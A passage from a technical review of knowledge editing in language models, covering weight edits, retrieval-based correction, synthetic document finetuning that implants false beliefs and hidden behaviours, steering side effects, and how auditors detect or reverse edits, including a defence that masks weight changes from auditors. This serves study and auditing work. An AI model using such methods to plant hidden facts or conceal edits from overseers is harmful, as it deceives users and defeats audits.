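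AlphaEdit, which confines its updates to directions that a sample of other facts barely uses, lasts much longer. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, edited Llama 3.1 (8B) with facts from zsRE and measured how many edited questions it answered correctly as the edits accumulated:

| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | Whole dataset |
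|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 75% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 80% | 74% | 69% |

Ren and colleagues list ROME but not r-ROME among their methods, so the fault that r-ROME corrects may have contributed to ROME's early collapse. That fault doesn't explain MEMIT's collapse between 500 and 1,000 edits.

AlphaEdit also did little harm to mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, averaged 53.5% on five mathematics tests before editing and 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits. With ROME, it averaged 50.7% after 10 edits and 0% after 100.

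### Why a small change might do great damage

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric reason why even small weight edits could damage unrelated abilities. Hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A change along a direction with little variation can be large compared with the usual variation there, even if it is small compared with the whole hidden state.

To measure this, they run the unedited model on $n$ inputs, subtract the average hidden state from each result and store the differences as the columns of a matrix $H$. A singular value decomposition of $H$ gives perpendicular directions $u_k$, each with a number $\sigma_k$. The typical size of the hidden states along $u_k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit changes a hidden state by $\Delta h$, the part of the change along $u_k$ is $c_k = u_k^T \Delta h$. Dividing its size by the typical size gives

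$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

When $R_k$ is above 1, the edit has moved the hidden state further along that direction than ordinary inputs usually do.

Suppose $n$ is 10,000 and an edit moves the hidden state by 0.05 along each of two directions. If $\sigma_k$ is 500 for the first direction, hidden states typically extend 5 units along it, so $R_k$ is 0.01. If $\sigma_k$ is 0.5 for the second, they typically extend 0.005 units, so $R_k$ is 10.

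The argument has three assumptions:

- Hidden states barely vary in some directions, which Ren and colleagues call dimensional collapse. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 (8B), the largest $\sigma_k$ was 40 million times the smallest.
- A single edit is small enough for a linear approximation to describe its effect on the hidden states.
- The directions $u_k$ stay roughly the same over a short series of edits.

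Under these assumptions, if $T$ edits all push the same way along a direction, $R_k$ becomes $T$ times as large. This is the worst case, since pushes in random directions would partly cancel and $R_k$ would grow only with $\sqrt{T}$. The third assumption also fails quickly in practice, because the directions with the least variation changed a great deal as edits accumulated. Ren and colleagues expect this to make the damage worse than their formula predicts.

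A large $R_k$ doesn't prove that an edit has harmed anything, because later layers might not use that direction. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and check whether $R_k$ is related to performance. As edits accumulated, typical $R_k$ correlated negatively with reliability, strongly for ROME (−0.86) and MEMIT (−0.96) but weakly for AlphaEdit (−0.20). However, $R_k$ and the damage both grow with the number of edits, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

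Other measurements in the paper fit the theory poorly. After one edit to Llama 3.1 with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, $R_k$ was above 1 in over 99.9% of directions in every sampled layer from 5 to 30. Yet the model still worked in all three cases, and further edits with AlphaEdit didn't make it collapse.

The measurements may also be flawed. In layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, all three methods moved the hidden states by the same average distance to two decimal places, for example 9.00 in layer 30. In layer 31, the distances were only 0.03 to 0.53. Three different edits would be unlikely to match so closely in five layers, so something common to all the measurements may account for most of the recorded change. Ren and colleagues describe their framework as "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory".

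### Weight edits against a list of facts

Their comparison of editing methods doesn't depend on the theory. It includes selective contextual reasoning (SCR), which *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) introduced as an alternative to weight editing. SCR keeps the new facts as text outside the model. For each question, a retriever finds the most relevant facts, and the model checks whether they bear on the question. If they do, SCR adds them to the prompt. Otherwise, the model answers without them. SCR is therefore a form of in-context editing in which the retriever and the model's check together serve as a scope detector.

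Many earlier studies gave the edited model the beginning of the correct answer and checked whether it predicted the next token. Ren and colleagues had the model write its whole answer and used another model, Qwen2.5-72B, to judge whether the answer was right. Qwen's judgments matched those of human judges in 96% of the 250 cases checked. The table gives the results on zsRE, in percent, after a full sequence of edits.

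| Model | Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Unedited | 2.70 | 2.40 | 14.26 | 3.68 |
| | AlphaEdit | 69.49 | 55.50 | 8.38 | 8.58 |
| | SCR | 84.40 | 75.56 | 16.03 | 46.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Unedited | 3.00 | 3.00 | 15.50 | 4.36 |
| | ROME | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | AlphaEdit | 46.00 | 35.00 | 8.00 | 7.62 |
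| | SCR | 90.00 | 90.00 | 15.50 | 45.26 |

With AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 learned most of the new answers but few of their consequences. Its portability score was 8.58, compared with 3.68 for the unedited model and 46.41 with SCR. SCR puts the new fact in the model's context, so the model can reason from it.

The locality scores seem to measure how often a model's answers match the dataset's reference answers, although Ren and colleagues define locality as giving the same answer as before the edit. Under that definition, every unedited model would score 100%, but the unedited reasoning model scores only 15.50%. AlphaEdit's 8.00% therefore means that the model lost about half of its correct answers, not 92% of them. SCR's 15.50% means no measurable loss.

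AlphaEdit's damage is clearer on datasets where the unedited model scores higher. On a set of false facts from Wikidata, unedited Llama 3.1 scored 30.19 on locality, compared with 1.33 after AlphaEdit and 28.43 with SCR. On ELKEN, whose edits describe whole events, the score fell from 56.73 to 19.96 after AlphaEdit and to 50.90 with SCR. AlphaEdit can evidently preserve a model's mathematical ability while seriously damaging its answers about other facts.

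SCR has side effects too. With Llama 2 (7B), it lowered the locality score on the Wikidata set from 29.68 to 11.63, perhaps because that model was worse at judging which facts were relevant. Qwen3-14B with SCR answered 49% of edited questions correctly when the store held one fact and 85% when it held all of them, which is hard to explain because a larger store should make retrieval harder. Three of the people who ran these tests also developed SCR.

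Weight edits have a further problem in reasoning models, which can begin with the edited answer and then abandon it. In one example, the edit named Dagobert as the father of Eteocles. The edited model began with "Dagobert", then reconsidered and settled on Clovis I.

Ren and colleagues also measured speed. Adding text to a store took the least time per edit, and changing weights took the most. Weight edits did not slow the model's answers, but SCR did, because it has to retrieve facts and process a longer prompt. No method was fast at both editing and answering. If a weight edit took 10 seconds longer to make and SCR added a tenth of a second to every question, the weight edit would save time after 100 questions.

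Despite these results, Ren and colleagues say weight editing may still work under carefully constrained conditions or with better safeguards against interference. They tested models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and AlphaEdit failed completely on two of them. They attribute this partly to its sensitivity to settings and architecture.

### Reality drift after training on synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) damages models differently. Its training documents often mention companies, people or products that don't exist. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that SDF caused what they call reality drift, in which models also treated unrelated fictional things as real.

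They measured it by comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" after prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", where Tavoxidine is a name they made up. SDF raised the probability Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%. For the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3% to 53%. These figures come from models trained with SDF to have hidden behaviours, such as a concern for animal welfare, not from models with an edited fact.

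Nutter and colleagues suspect that the starting point is to blame. Developers first pretrain a base model on a large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and act as an assistant. Researchers usually apply SDF to the post-trained model, where it may interfere with what post-training taught. Nutter and colleagues instead train the base model on the documents and add the resulting weight change to the post-trained model:

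$$\theta_{graft} = \theta_{post} + \Delta_{SDF}$$

They call this grafting. The grafted Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 25% probability of being real and the Tyrell Corporation 18%, so grafting reduced the drift but did not remove it.

They also used both methods to install five false claims in Qwen3-14B. Grafting installed the claims slightly less strongly than ordinary SDF, so they added a fairer comparison with the earliest stage of ordinary SDF that had installed them as strongly as grafting did.

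| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false claims | Capability | Gap between real and made-up things | Strength of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary SDF, full training | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Ordinary SDF, equal belief | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Capability is the average score on tests of knowledge, instruction following and tool use. The gap is the difference in the average probability of being real, in percentage points. For the last column, the model chose between two items at a time from a set of 500. A score of 100 means it always preferred the same item in a pair, and 0 means it chose at random.

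When both methods produced equal belief, ordinary SDF lowered the model's capability by 12.6 points and grafting lowered it by 0.8. Stopping ordinary SDF early would not have prevented reality drift, because the gap was even smaller at the earlier stage than at the end.

The model's hidden states changed somewhat differently from its answers. In the experiments with hidden behaviours, Nutter and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from hidden states whether a statement is true. Ordinary SDF lowered the average probe score for real things in Qwen3-14B from 76% to 60%, but raised the score for made-up things only from 45% to 50%. The model may therefore have lost some of its ability to tell real things from made-up ones, rather than come to believe in each made-up thing.

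Another remedy is to put a fixed tag before every training document, so that the model can associate the claims with the tag. In models trained with ordinary SDF, this lowered the average probability that they assigned to made-up things being real from 58.8% to 27.7%, but it also weakened the behaviour the training was meant to install.

Grafting also weakens the intended behaviour in some models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the average score for that behaviour was 42.5 out of 100 with grafting and 74.6 with ordinary SDF, so grafting may do less damage partly because it is a weaker intervention. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, the intended behaviour was about equally strong with both methods, and grafting avoided 37% of the drift.

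Nutter and colleagues also tested what happens when the documents come before post-training, which grafting is meant to imitate. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the documents and then post-trained it themselves on 200,000 examples. The resulting model's probability that made-up things were real was only 5 points higher than a control model's. In this setup, grafting avoided just 34% of the drift that ordinary SDF caused, but it prevented a collapse in arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the control model scored 82%, the grafted model 65% and the model with ordinary SDF 3%.

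### Side effects of steering

Activation steering leaves the stored weights intact but can still damage answers while it runs. With factual edits, much of the damage comes from the scope detector. MEGA's detector, for example, wrongly accepted about a ninth of unrelated prompts. The same problem occurs in much larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that steers a token only if its hidden state falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. In Llama-3.3-70B, neutral tokens also fell on that side, so the method steered harmless text too, and accuracy on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, fell by 16 points. A version that steered towards compassion largely preserved the model's abilities.

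Steering can also worsen results on relevant inputs that need no correction. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that vectors with a positive average effect still made results worse for a large share of inputs. The harm was often greatest where the unsteered model already preferred the right answer. An average success rate can hide these losses because gains on other inputs outweigh them.

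The strength of a steering vector also affects how much capability the model loses. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model learns during training to handle hidden states from a limited region. A small steering vector keeps the hidden state near that region, while a large one pushes it so far away that later layers no longer process it properly. This hypothesis fits the results in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025), where scores on MMLU and a harder version of it mostly held at low strength and fell at high strength.

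The safe range differs between models. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) calls a model healthy if at most 20% of its answers are empty, nearly empty or stuck in repetition. Mistral 7B met this standard at strengths from −2.5 to 2.5. At −6, and at 6 or more, at least 80% of its answers were unusable. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and warns that a strongly steered model may seem less sycophantic only because its text has broken down. A test of a factual edit could mislead in the same way if it checked only that the model had stopped saying "Paris".

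Side effects can also depend on how many tokens are steered. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) studies cases where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. With the best settings of competing methods applied to every token, the models' answers on MMLU degenerated into strings that looked like web addresses. The paper's own method had only small side effects.

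Steering doesn't always reduce capability. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the hidden state within a plane instead of adding a vector, so the hidden state's length doesn't change. Most of the models tested kept their benchmark scores across the full circle of angles, except Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse between 160° and 280°. The paper attributes this to several features sharing the plane, which it suggests is more likely in small models.

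### Interference between steering vectors

Adding two steering vectors at once can weaken or strengthen the effect of both. Suppose each has length 10 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5. Each vector's component along the other then has length 5 and points the opposite way, so each cancels half of the other's intended shift.

However, geometry alone is a poor guide to how steering changes a model's behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so that steering behaviour A could strengthen B while steering B weakened A. The similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of these effects. Checking only that the vectors point in different directions could therefore miss most of the interference.

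The method for finding a vector also affects the result. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared two ways to make Llama 3.1 (8B) invent fewer facts that its source material neither supported nor contradicted. One also reduced another kind of hallucination, while the other increased it. Steering only when a condition was met often reduced side effects with little loss of effectiveness.

These studies concern behaviours rather than facts. SAKE and MEGA have a separate map for each fact, so two factual edits interfere directly only when both detectors accept the same prompt. This should be rare for unrelated facts but could easily happen with two edits about the Eiffel Tower.

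Benchmarks have also measured too few side effects to show whether steering's benefits outweigh its harms. AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, checks only instruction following and fluency, according to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026). The newer paper adds tests of other abilities, safety and reliability, and compares steering with a prompt that asks for the same change. On both models it tested, any steering method that had a stronger intended effect than the prompt also had greater side effects. This result depends on how the paper combines different kinds of damage into one score, but it suggests that an operator should try a prompt before steering.

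### Switching the edit off

Turning off steering restores the original model exactly. An operator can run the same questions with steering on and off to see which answers it changes. Making the same comparison after a weight edit requires a saved copy of the original weights and enough memory or time to run both versions.

Being able to switch an edit off limits how long its damage lasts but doesn't reduce the damage while the edit is active. Suppose a weight edit spoils one answer in a thousand. If a scope detector wrongly accepts one unrelated question in ten, and steering spoils each of those answers, then steering does 100 times as much damage while both edits are in use. Without a detector, a steering vector affects every input, as a weight edit does.

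Repeated edits are also easier to undo individually when they are stored outside the model. If the 1,000th MEMIT edit ruins a model, the operator needs an earlier copy of the weights or a record of each change to subtract. With SCR, the operator only has to delete one sentence.

Some weight edits can be turned off too. Nutter and colleagues trained most of their SDF changes as LoRA adapters, which an operator can store separately from the model. While the adapter is loaded, reality drift can affect any question, but unloading it restores the original weights. The operator can no longer do this once someone merges the adapter into the model file and discards the original.

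## Can an auditor find, read and undo an edit?

An auditor who has only the model file can often find a weight edit but cannot find a prompt or a steering map, because the file contains neither. An auditor who also has the serving code and its logs can easily find and remove prompts and maps, but still needs a saved copy of the original weights or of the change to undo a weight edit exactly.

Suppose an operator's model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and an outside auditor wants to know why. The auditor has four questions to answer:

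- Detection: has anyone edited the model?
- Reading: which fact did they change, and to what?
- Testing: how does the model behave with and without the edit?
- Removal: can the original model be restored exactly?

The answers in the table are for an auditor who has no copy of the original weights. The answers for prompts and steering maps follow from where those edits are stored, while the answers for weight edits come mostly from experiments.

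| Access | Edit | Detection | Reading | Testing | Exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Prompt | Only by asking about the right fact | Perhaps, if the model repeats its prompt | No | No |
| | Steering map or weight edit | Only by asking about the right fact | The new answer only | No | No |
| Weights only | Prompt or steering map | No | No | No | No |
| | Weight edit | Often | In part | Approximately | No |
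| Weights, serving code and logs | Prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Steering map | Yes | Mostly, by running it | Yes | Yes |
| | Weight edit | Often, or yes if logged | In part, or fully if logged | Approximately | No |

### Queries alone

An edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome is easy to notice, but one that changes a small company's headquarters could go unnoticed. Even when the auditor asks about the edited fact, a wrong answer may be an ordinary mistake rather than the result of an edit.

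Unusually high confidence in an answer can be a clue that a fact was edited, if the service reports probabilities. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 facts before and after ROME edits. GPT-2 XL assigned the original answers an average probability of 4.5% before editing and the new answers 87% after. In LLaMA 3.2 (3B), both averages were 0.02% or lower, so confidence would be a poor clue.

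*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trains a simple classifier to tell edited facts from facts learned in pretraining. The classifier needed little training data and still worked on facts from a different domain. But besides output probabilities, it uses hidden states, which most online services don't provide. The auditor also has to supply each fact to check, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* considers it highly impractical to assume that anyone has a list of facts that might have been edited.

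### The edited file alone

A ROME edit can leave a visible pattern in the weights of the layer it changes. The edit adds a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same vector. If most of the multipliers have the same sign, the edit moves the rows of the layer's weight matrix towards a common direction.

The rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are at a right angle. Adding $2 \times (1,1)$ to the first and $3 \times (1,1)$ to the second gives $(3,2)$ and $(3,4)$, and the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 0.94. Adding $-2 \times (1,1)$ to the second row instead gives $(-2,-1)$, which points in nearly the opposite direction to $(3,2)$.

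In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the multiples had the same sign, according to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. Editing a matrix in GPT-2 XL made its rows 60 to 200 times as similar on average, depending on the relation, so the edited layer was easy to identify. In Llama 3 (8B), the signs were split about evenly, so similar and opposed pairs of rows cancelled out in the average, which no longer revealed the edited layer.

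Another test worked on Llama 3 too, though less clearly. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size, and a ROME edit tends to show up in the largest ones. The researchers removed up to 15 of these pieces, one after another, and each time had the model continue 100 unrelated passages from Wikipedia. An edited GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage, compared with 1.37 for the unedited model. For Llama 3, the figures were 1.84 and 1.36.

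The file can also reveal the new answer. The researchers trained the paper's decoder, EditScope, on 600 edited versions of a matrix. They put each version into the model in turn and trained the other weights in one layer until the model named the new object in response to a fixed, meaningless input. The table below shows how often EditScope named the right object for edits it had not been trained on. The last column shows how often removing the largest pieces of the edited matrices restored the original answer, meaning that the next token matched the original model's.

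| Method | Model | New object identified | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99% | 95% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 98% | 80% |
| ROME | Llama 3 (8B) | 96% | 80% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91% | 63% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91% | 55% |
| MEMIT | Mistral (7B) | 66% | 75% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 2% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 (8B) | 3% | 64% |

These results are for models with one edit each. After 1,000 MEMIT edits in one batch, the researchers restored between 47% and 67% of the original answers, depending on the model.

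EditScope doesn't identify the subject, so an auditor would learn that somebody had written "Rome" into the model, but not that the edit concerned the Eiffel Tower. A separate classifier predicted the relation from the edited matrix. Among 30 possible relations, it picked the right one 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for a baseline.

EditScope also needs practice edits, which the researchers made on the unedited model. An auditor with only the edited model would have to make them on top of the suspected edit, and that may work less well.

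The decoder fails almost completely on AlphaEdit's edits. According to the paper, this is because AlphaEdit makes the new object less prominent in the weights than ROME does. AlphaEdit's edits could be reversed, but this required removing 475 pieces from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, compared with 15 or fewer for ROME.

The restoration rates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the number of pieces that worked best for each model, which an auditor who didn't know the original answers couldn't do. Removing an edit was easier than recovering the answer it had replaced. At the best setting for ROME on Llama 3, the new answer survived in 6% of cases, but the original returned in only 80%.

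Holmov and colleagues reversed edits with a mask, a fixed pattern that sets chosen weights in an edited matrix to zero. They trained one mask for each combination of model and editing method. On unseen edits in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen2.5, zeroing 5% to 15% of a layer's weights made the old object more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases. The model's top prediction was the same as before the edit in 60% to 78% of cases.

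A mask that was never trained on a fact can hardly supply it, so the model must usually have kept the old answer. This supports Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit in one layer overrides what other layers contribute. Holmov and colleagues think the edited layer sends out an unusually strong signal, which attention in later layers passes on at the expense of the old fact. When they applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that this mechanism is necessary, but more than a third of the edits still succeeded without the masked weights. The test facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, so the masks may work less well on other kinds of facts.

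### Comparing two versions

An auditor who has the weights from before and after an edit can subtract one from the other to isolate the change. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference reveals about ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits. Their method requires both sets of weights, knowledge of the developer's editing method and settings, and lists of candidate subjects and question wordings that include the true ones.

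With this access, they identified 93% to 100% of the edited subjects in batches of 10 to 100 MEMIT or AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, Llama 3 (8B) and Qwen2.5 (7B). Comparing only the two models' output probabilities worked nearly as well for some small batches, but with 100 edits it identified 43% to 96% of the subjects, depending mainly on the model.

The wording of the edited question was harder to recover. For MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the correct wording was the first guess 35% to 57% of the time and among the first 20 guesses at least 94% of the time. An auditor who knows the subject and the question can get the original answer from the unedited model. For batches of 100 edits, that answer was among the first 20 results for 74% to 81% of CounterFact facts and 42% to 65% of zsRE facts.

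Comparing a model's weights before and after an update helps an auditor check whether the update contains only the corrections the developer announced, but it can also expose private information. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it no longer gives out a woman's phone number, then publishes the new weights while the old ones are still available for download. The old model could already reveal the number, but few people would have known to ask about her. Now someone who compares the two files can identify her as the subject of the edit and ask the old model for her number.

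Sun and colleagues also propose a defence that makes the weight change match unrelated real subjects as well. They tested it by ranking candidate subjects by how well each matched the change. With 100 edits, a perfect ranking would put the edited subjects first, giving them an average rank of 50.5. With MEMIT on Llama 3, their average rank was 51 without the defence and 394 with a moderately strong defence, while edits still succeeded 96% of the time. At a higher strength, AlphaEdit's success rate fell from 94% to 46%.

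The defence would hinder an honest auditor just as much. Sun and colleagues prove that an auditor can't tell from the structure of the weight change alone whether a developer has used the defence. A developer could therefore use it to protect people's privacy or to hide a false fact.

Training on synthetic documents leaves a different kind of trace. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare hidden states instead of weights. They run the same 10,000 passages of unrelated text through a model before and after training, then average the differences between the two sets of hidden states in a middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. They translate these averages into words and also use the averages as steering vectors to see what the model writes.

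One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its average difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers steered the model with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about baking.

An agent based on GPT-5 received such results and could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. The test covered 33 models, 20 of which had false facts implanted through synthetic documents. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could use 50 prompts but didn't have the activation differences. It scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on only 30% of the models, so an auditor might learn that a model had been trained on documents about baking without learning which claims were false.

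The method needs an earlier version of the model, but not necessarily the one from immediately before the training. For five false facts in two models, the agent did about as well when it compared the finetuned chat model with the base model. This helps an auditor when the developer has published the base model.

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. Every training document is about the same topic, so the model can reduce its errors by representing that topic all the time. Mixing in ordinary text weakens the trace, and when half the data was ordinary text, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2. The mixture also weakened the implanted facts, most clearly in a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A ROME edit would probably also be hard to find this way, because it should barely change the hidden states for text that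 doesn't mention its subject.

### Edits outside the model file

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. It almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, so a matching checksum shows that an operator is using the weights the developer published. It doesn't show that the service gives the answers those weights would give by themselves.

SAKE, for example, stores its maps and scope detector in separate files, so the model file's checksum still matches and methods for tracing weight edits can't detect the change. Inspecting the weights won't reveal a false fact in the system prompt either, for the same reason. Steering folded into the weights is an exception, because it changes the model file.

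An auditor with the published weights and access to the service can put the same questions to both and compare the answers. This reveals an edit only if one of the questions triggers it. If a scope detector responds to one question in 10,000, 1,000 random questions have about a 10% chance of including one that triggers it. Random token sampling and quantization can also make the answers differ without an edit.

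An auditor with access to the serving code can solve most of this problem. A prompt is plain text. A SAKE map consists of numbers, so the auditor can't simply read the fact in it, but can compare the model's answers with the map on and off. If the operator kept the prompts used to fit the map, those would also reveal the fact.

### Exact removal

Editing the original fact back in may not undo a weight edit. Scialanga and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which this inverse edit failed to return the model to its original form and severely harmed its overall performance.

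ROME's procedure suggests one reason. In the two-dimensional example, the matrix originally returned $(1,0)$ for the key $(1,0)$, and the edit changed this output to $(0,2)$. An inverse edit can use any value that makes "Paris" probable again, and that value might be $(2, 0.5)$. The model would then give the right city, but the matrix still wouldn't return $(1,0)$, and other facts about the tower depend on the same output.

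A saved copy of the original weights avoids this problem, but restoring it also removes any later edits. An operator who recorded each weight change separately can subtract only the unwanted one. If it was the only edit, this restores the original weights exactly, apart from rounding. If other edits followed, subtracting it may disturb them, because the editor calculated them with the earlier change in place. Further training can't replace either record, because it can gradually erase an edit without restoring the old answer.

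Steering maps are easier to remove one at a time. Scialanga and colleagues argue that adding or removing a SAKE edit has limited effects on the others because each edit has its own map. They don't report an experiment that tests this. But if two scope detectors accept the same question, removing the map that acts first would change the hidden state that the second map receives.

### Records that would make edits auditable

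The following list is an inference from how the edits work. The studies discussed here don't test record-keeping.

| Edit | Records an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Prompt or store of facts | Every version of the text, with dates; for each answer, the version in use and the facts retrieved |
| Steering map | The map, scope detector and serving code, with checksums; the prompts used to fit the map; for each answer, which maps the software applied |
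| ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit | The original file or each weight change; checksums from before and after; the subject, relation, old object and new object; the method, its settings and the order of the edits |
| Synthetic document finetuning | The documents and any ordinary text mixed with them; the starting weights; the training settings; the adapter, if there was one |

For every kind of edit, the records should also include who made it, when and why. These records matter most for prompts and steering maps, which an operator can change between answers without leaving a trace in the model file.

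An auditor could check the records by asking a logged question again, using the recorded components. If the answer doesn't match, either the records are incomplete or the software chose its words at random. The log should therefore include the sampling settings and the random seed, the number that determines the random choices.

Edit records can leak private information. If a developer edits out a phone number, a complete record of the edit may contain the number. The developer could give auditors access to the full record and publish only its checksum. The auditors could then use the checksum to confirm that nobody had rewritten the record since.

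## Which edit suits which safety purpose?

The evidence favours correcting a fact in a hosted service by retrieving the right text and adding it to the prompt. A correction to a released model has to be in the weights. Researchers who want to know what a hidden state represents need activation edits. Those who want to give a model a false belief for a safety test usually need to train it on synthetic documents. Some of this advice comes from experiments designed for the purpose, but much of it is inferred from results on benchmark facts.

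| Purpose | Properties needed | Method the evidence favours | Failure to watch for | Tested for this purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing what a hidden state represents | Acts at one place; exact removal | Activation edit | The edit works at a place the model doesn't normally use | Yes |
| Correcting a false statement in a hosted service | Works for paraphrases; leaves other answers alone; easy to update | Retrieved text in the prompt | Retrieval misses the question and the old answer returns | On benchmark facts, not real complaints |
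| Urgent correction | Speed; easy removal | Retrieved text, or a filter if the harm is serious | The stopgap hides a faulty lasting correction | No, inferred |
| Correction in released weights | Works in every copy; survives further training | Weight edit, tested on each model | Fine-tuning erases it, or it damages other answers | In part |
| False belief for an evaluation or a flawed test model | The model acts on the belief and keeps it when challenged; little other damage | Synthetic document finetuning | The training changes the behaviour under study | Yes, with mixed results |
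| Limiting hazardous knowledge | Nobody can recover the information | Neither kind of edit by itself | The model stops giving the answer but keeps the information | No, inferred from ordinary facts |

### Testing what a hidden state represents

An activation edit is suitable for testing what a single hidden state carries, because it can act on one token in one layer and the researcher can then run the same prompt without it. For example, a researcher who suspects that the hidden state at "Tower" carries the tower's location can replace only that state and check whether the answer changes. A weight edit is less suitable because it can change the output at every token, which makes it hard to attribute a new answer to one hidden state.

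Researchers already use activation edits for this purpose, as in causal tracing and in Li and colleagues' text-adventure experiment.

The main risk is reading too much into a successful edit. Wang and Veitch found that optimized edits worked about as well at random attention heads as at carefully chosen ones. A state copied from another run is probably better evidence than an optimized vector, because the model produced it in the ordinary way. The researcher should also copy states at other tokens and layers to check whether the effect is specific to the suspected location.

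### Correcting a false statement in a hosted service

Ren and colleagues found that SCR, which retrieves relevant facts and adds them to the prompt, did better than AlphaEdit. An earlier study by He and colleagues tested SCR against other editing methods by giving 1,301 new facts from zsRE, one after another, to Llama 3.1 (8B).

AlphaEdit and SCR worked on about the same share of paraphrases, 65% and 67%. SCR did better on consequences (41% against 14%) and kept 99% of the correct answers to questions outside the edit's scope, while AlphaEdit kept 76%. On 839 false facts from Wikidata, where out-of-scope questions are harder to tell apart from the edited ones, SCR kept 98% and AlphaEdit 17%.

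An activation edit called GRACE rarely worked on paraphrases. GRACE stores edited hidden states and uses one when the model's current state is close enough to a stored key. It gave the new answer to 97% of the original zsRE questions but only 3.7% of paraphrases, barely more than the unedited model (3.1%). In a test on Llama 2, accepting more distant matches hardly helped. An operator could use GRACE to correct the answer to the exact question in a complaint, and the model could still give the false answer to someone who worded the question differently. SAKE and MEGA work on far more paraphrases, but they need many example prompts for each fact.

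### The noyb complaints

The privacy group noyb has filed two complaints about false personal information in ChatGPT. Both rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected.

The April 2024 complaint concerns a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him, and he asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data. It said it could filter or block information for certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but this would block everything about him. noyb asked the Austrian data protection authority to investigate, order OpenAI to comply with the law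 and impose a fine.

The March 2025 complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely told him that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third (Fortune, 2025). noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to stop it producing inaccurate results about him.

OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that newer versions search the web, which makes such claims "less likely", according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. noyb accepted that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer but said the false information was still in the system, according to TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*.

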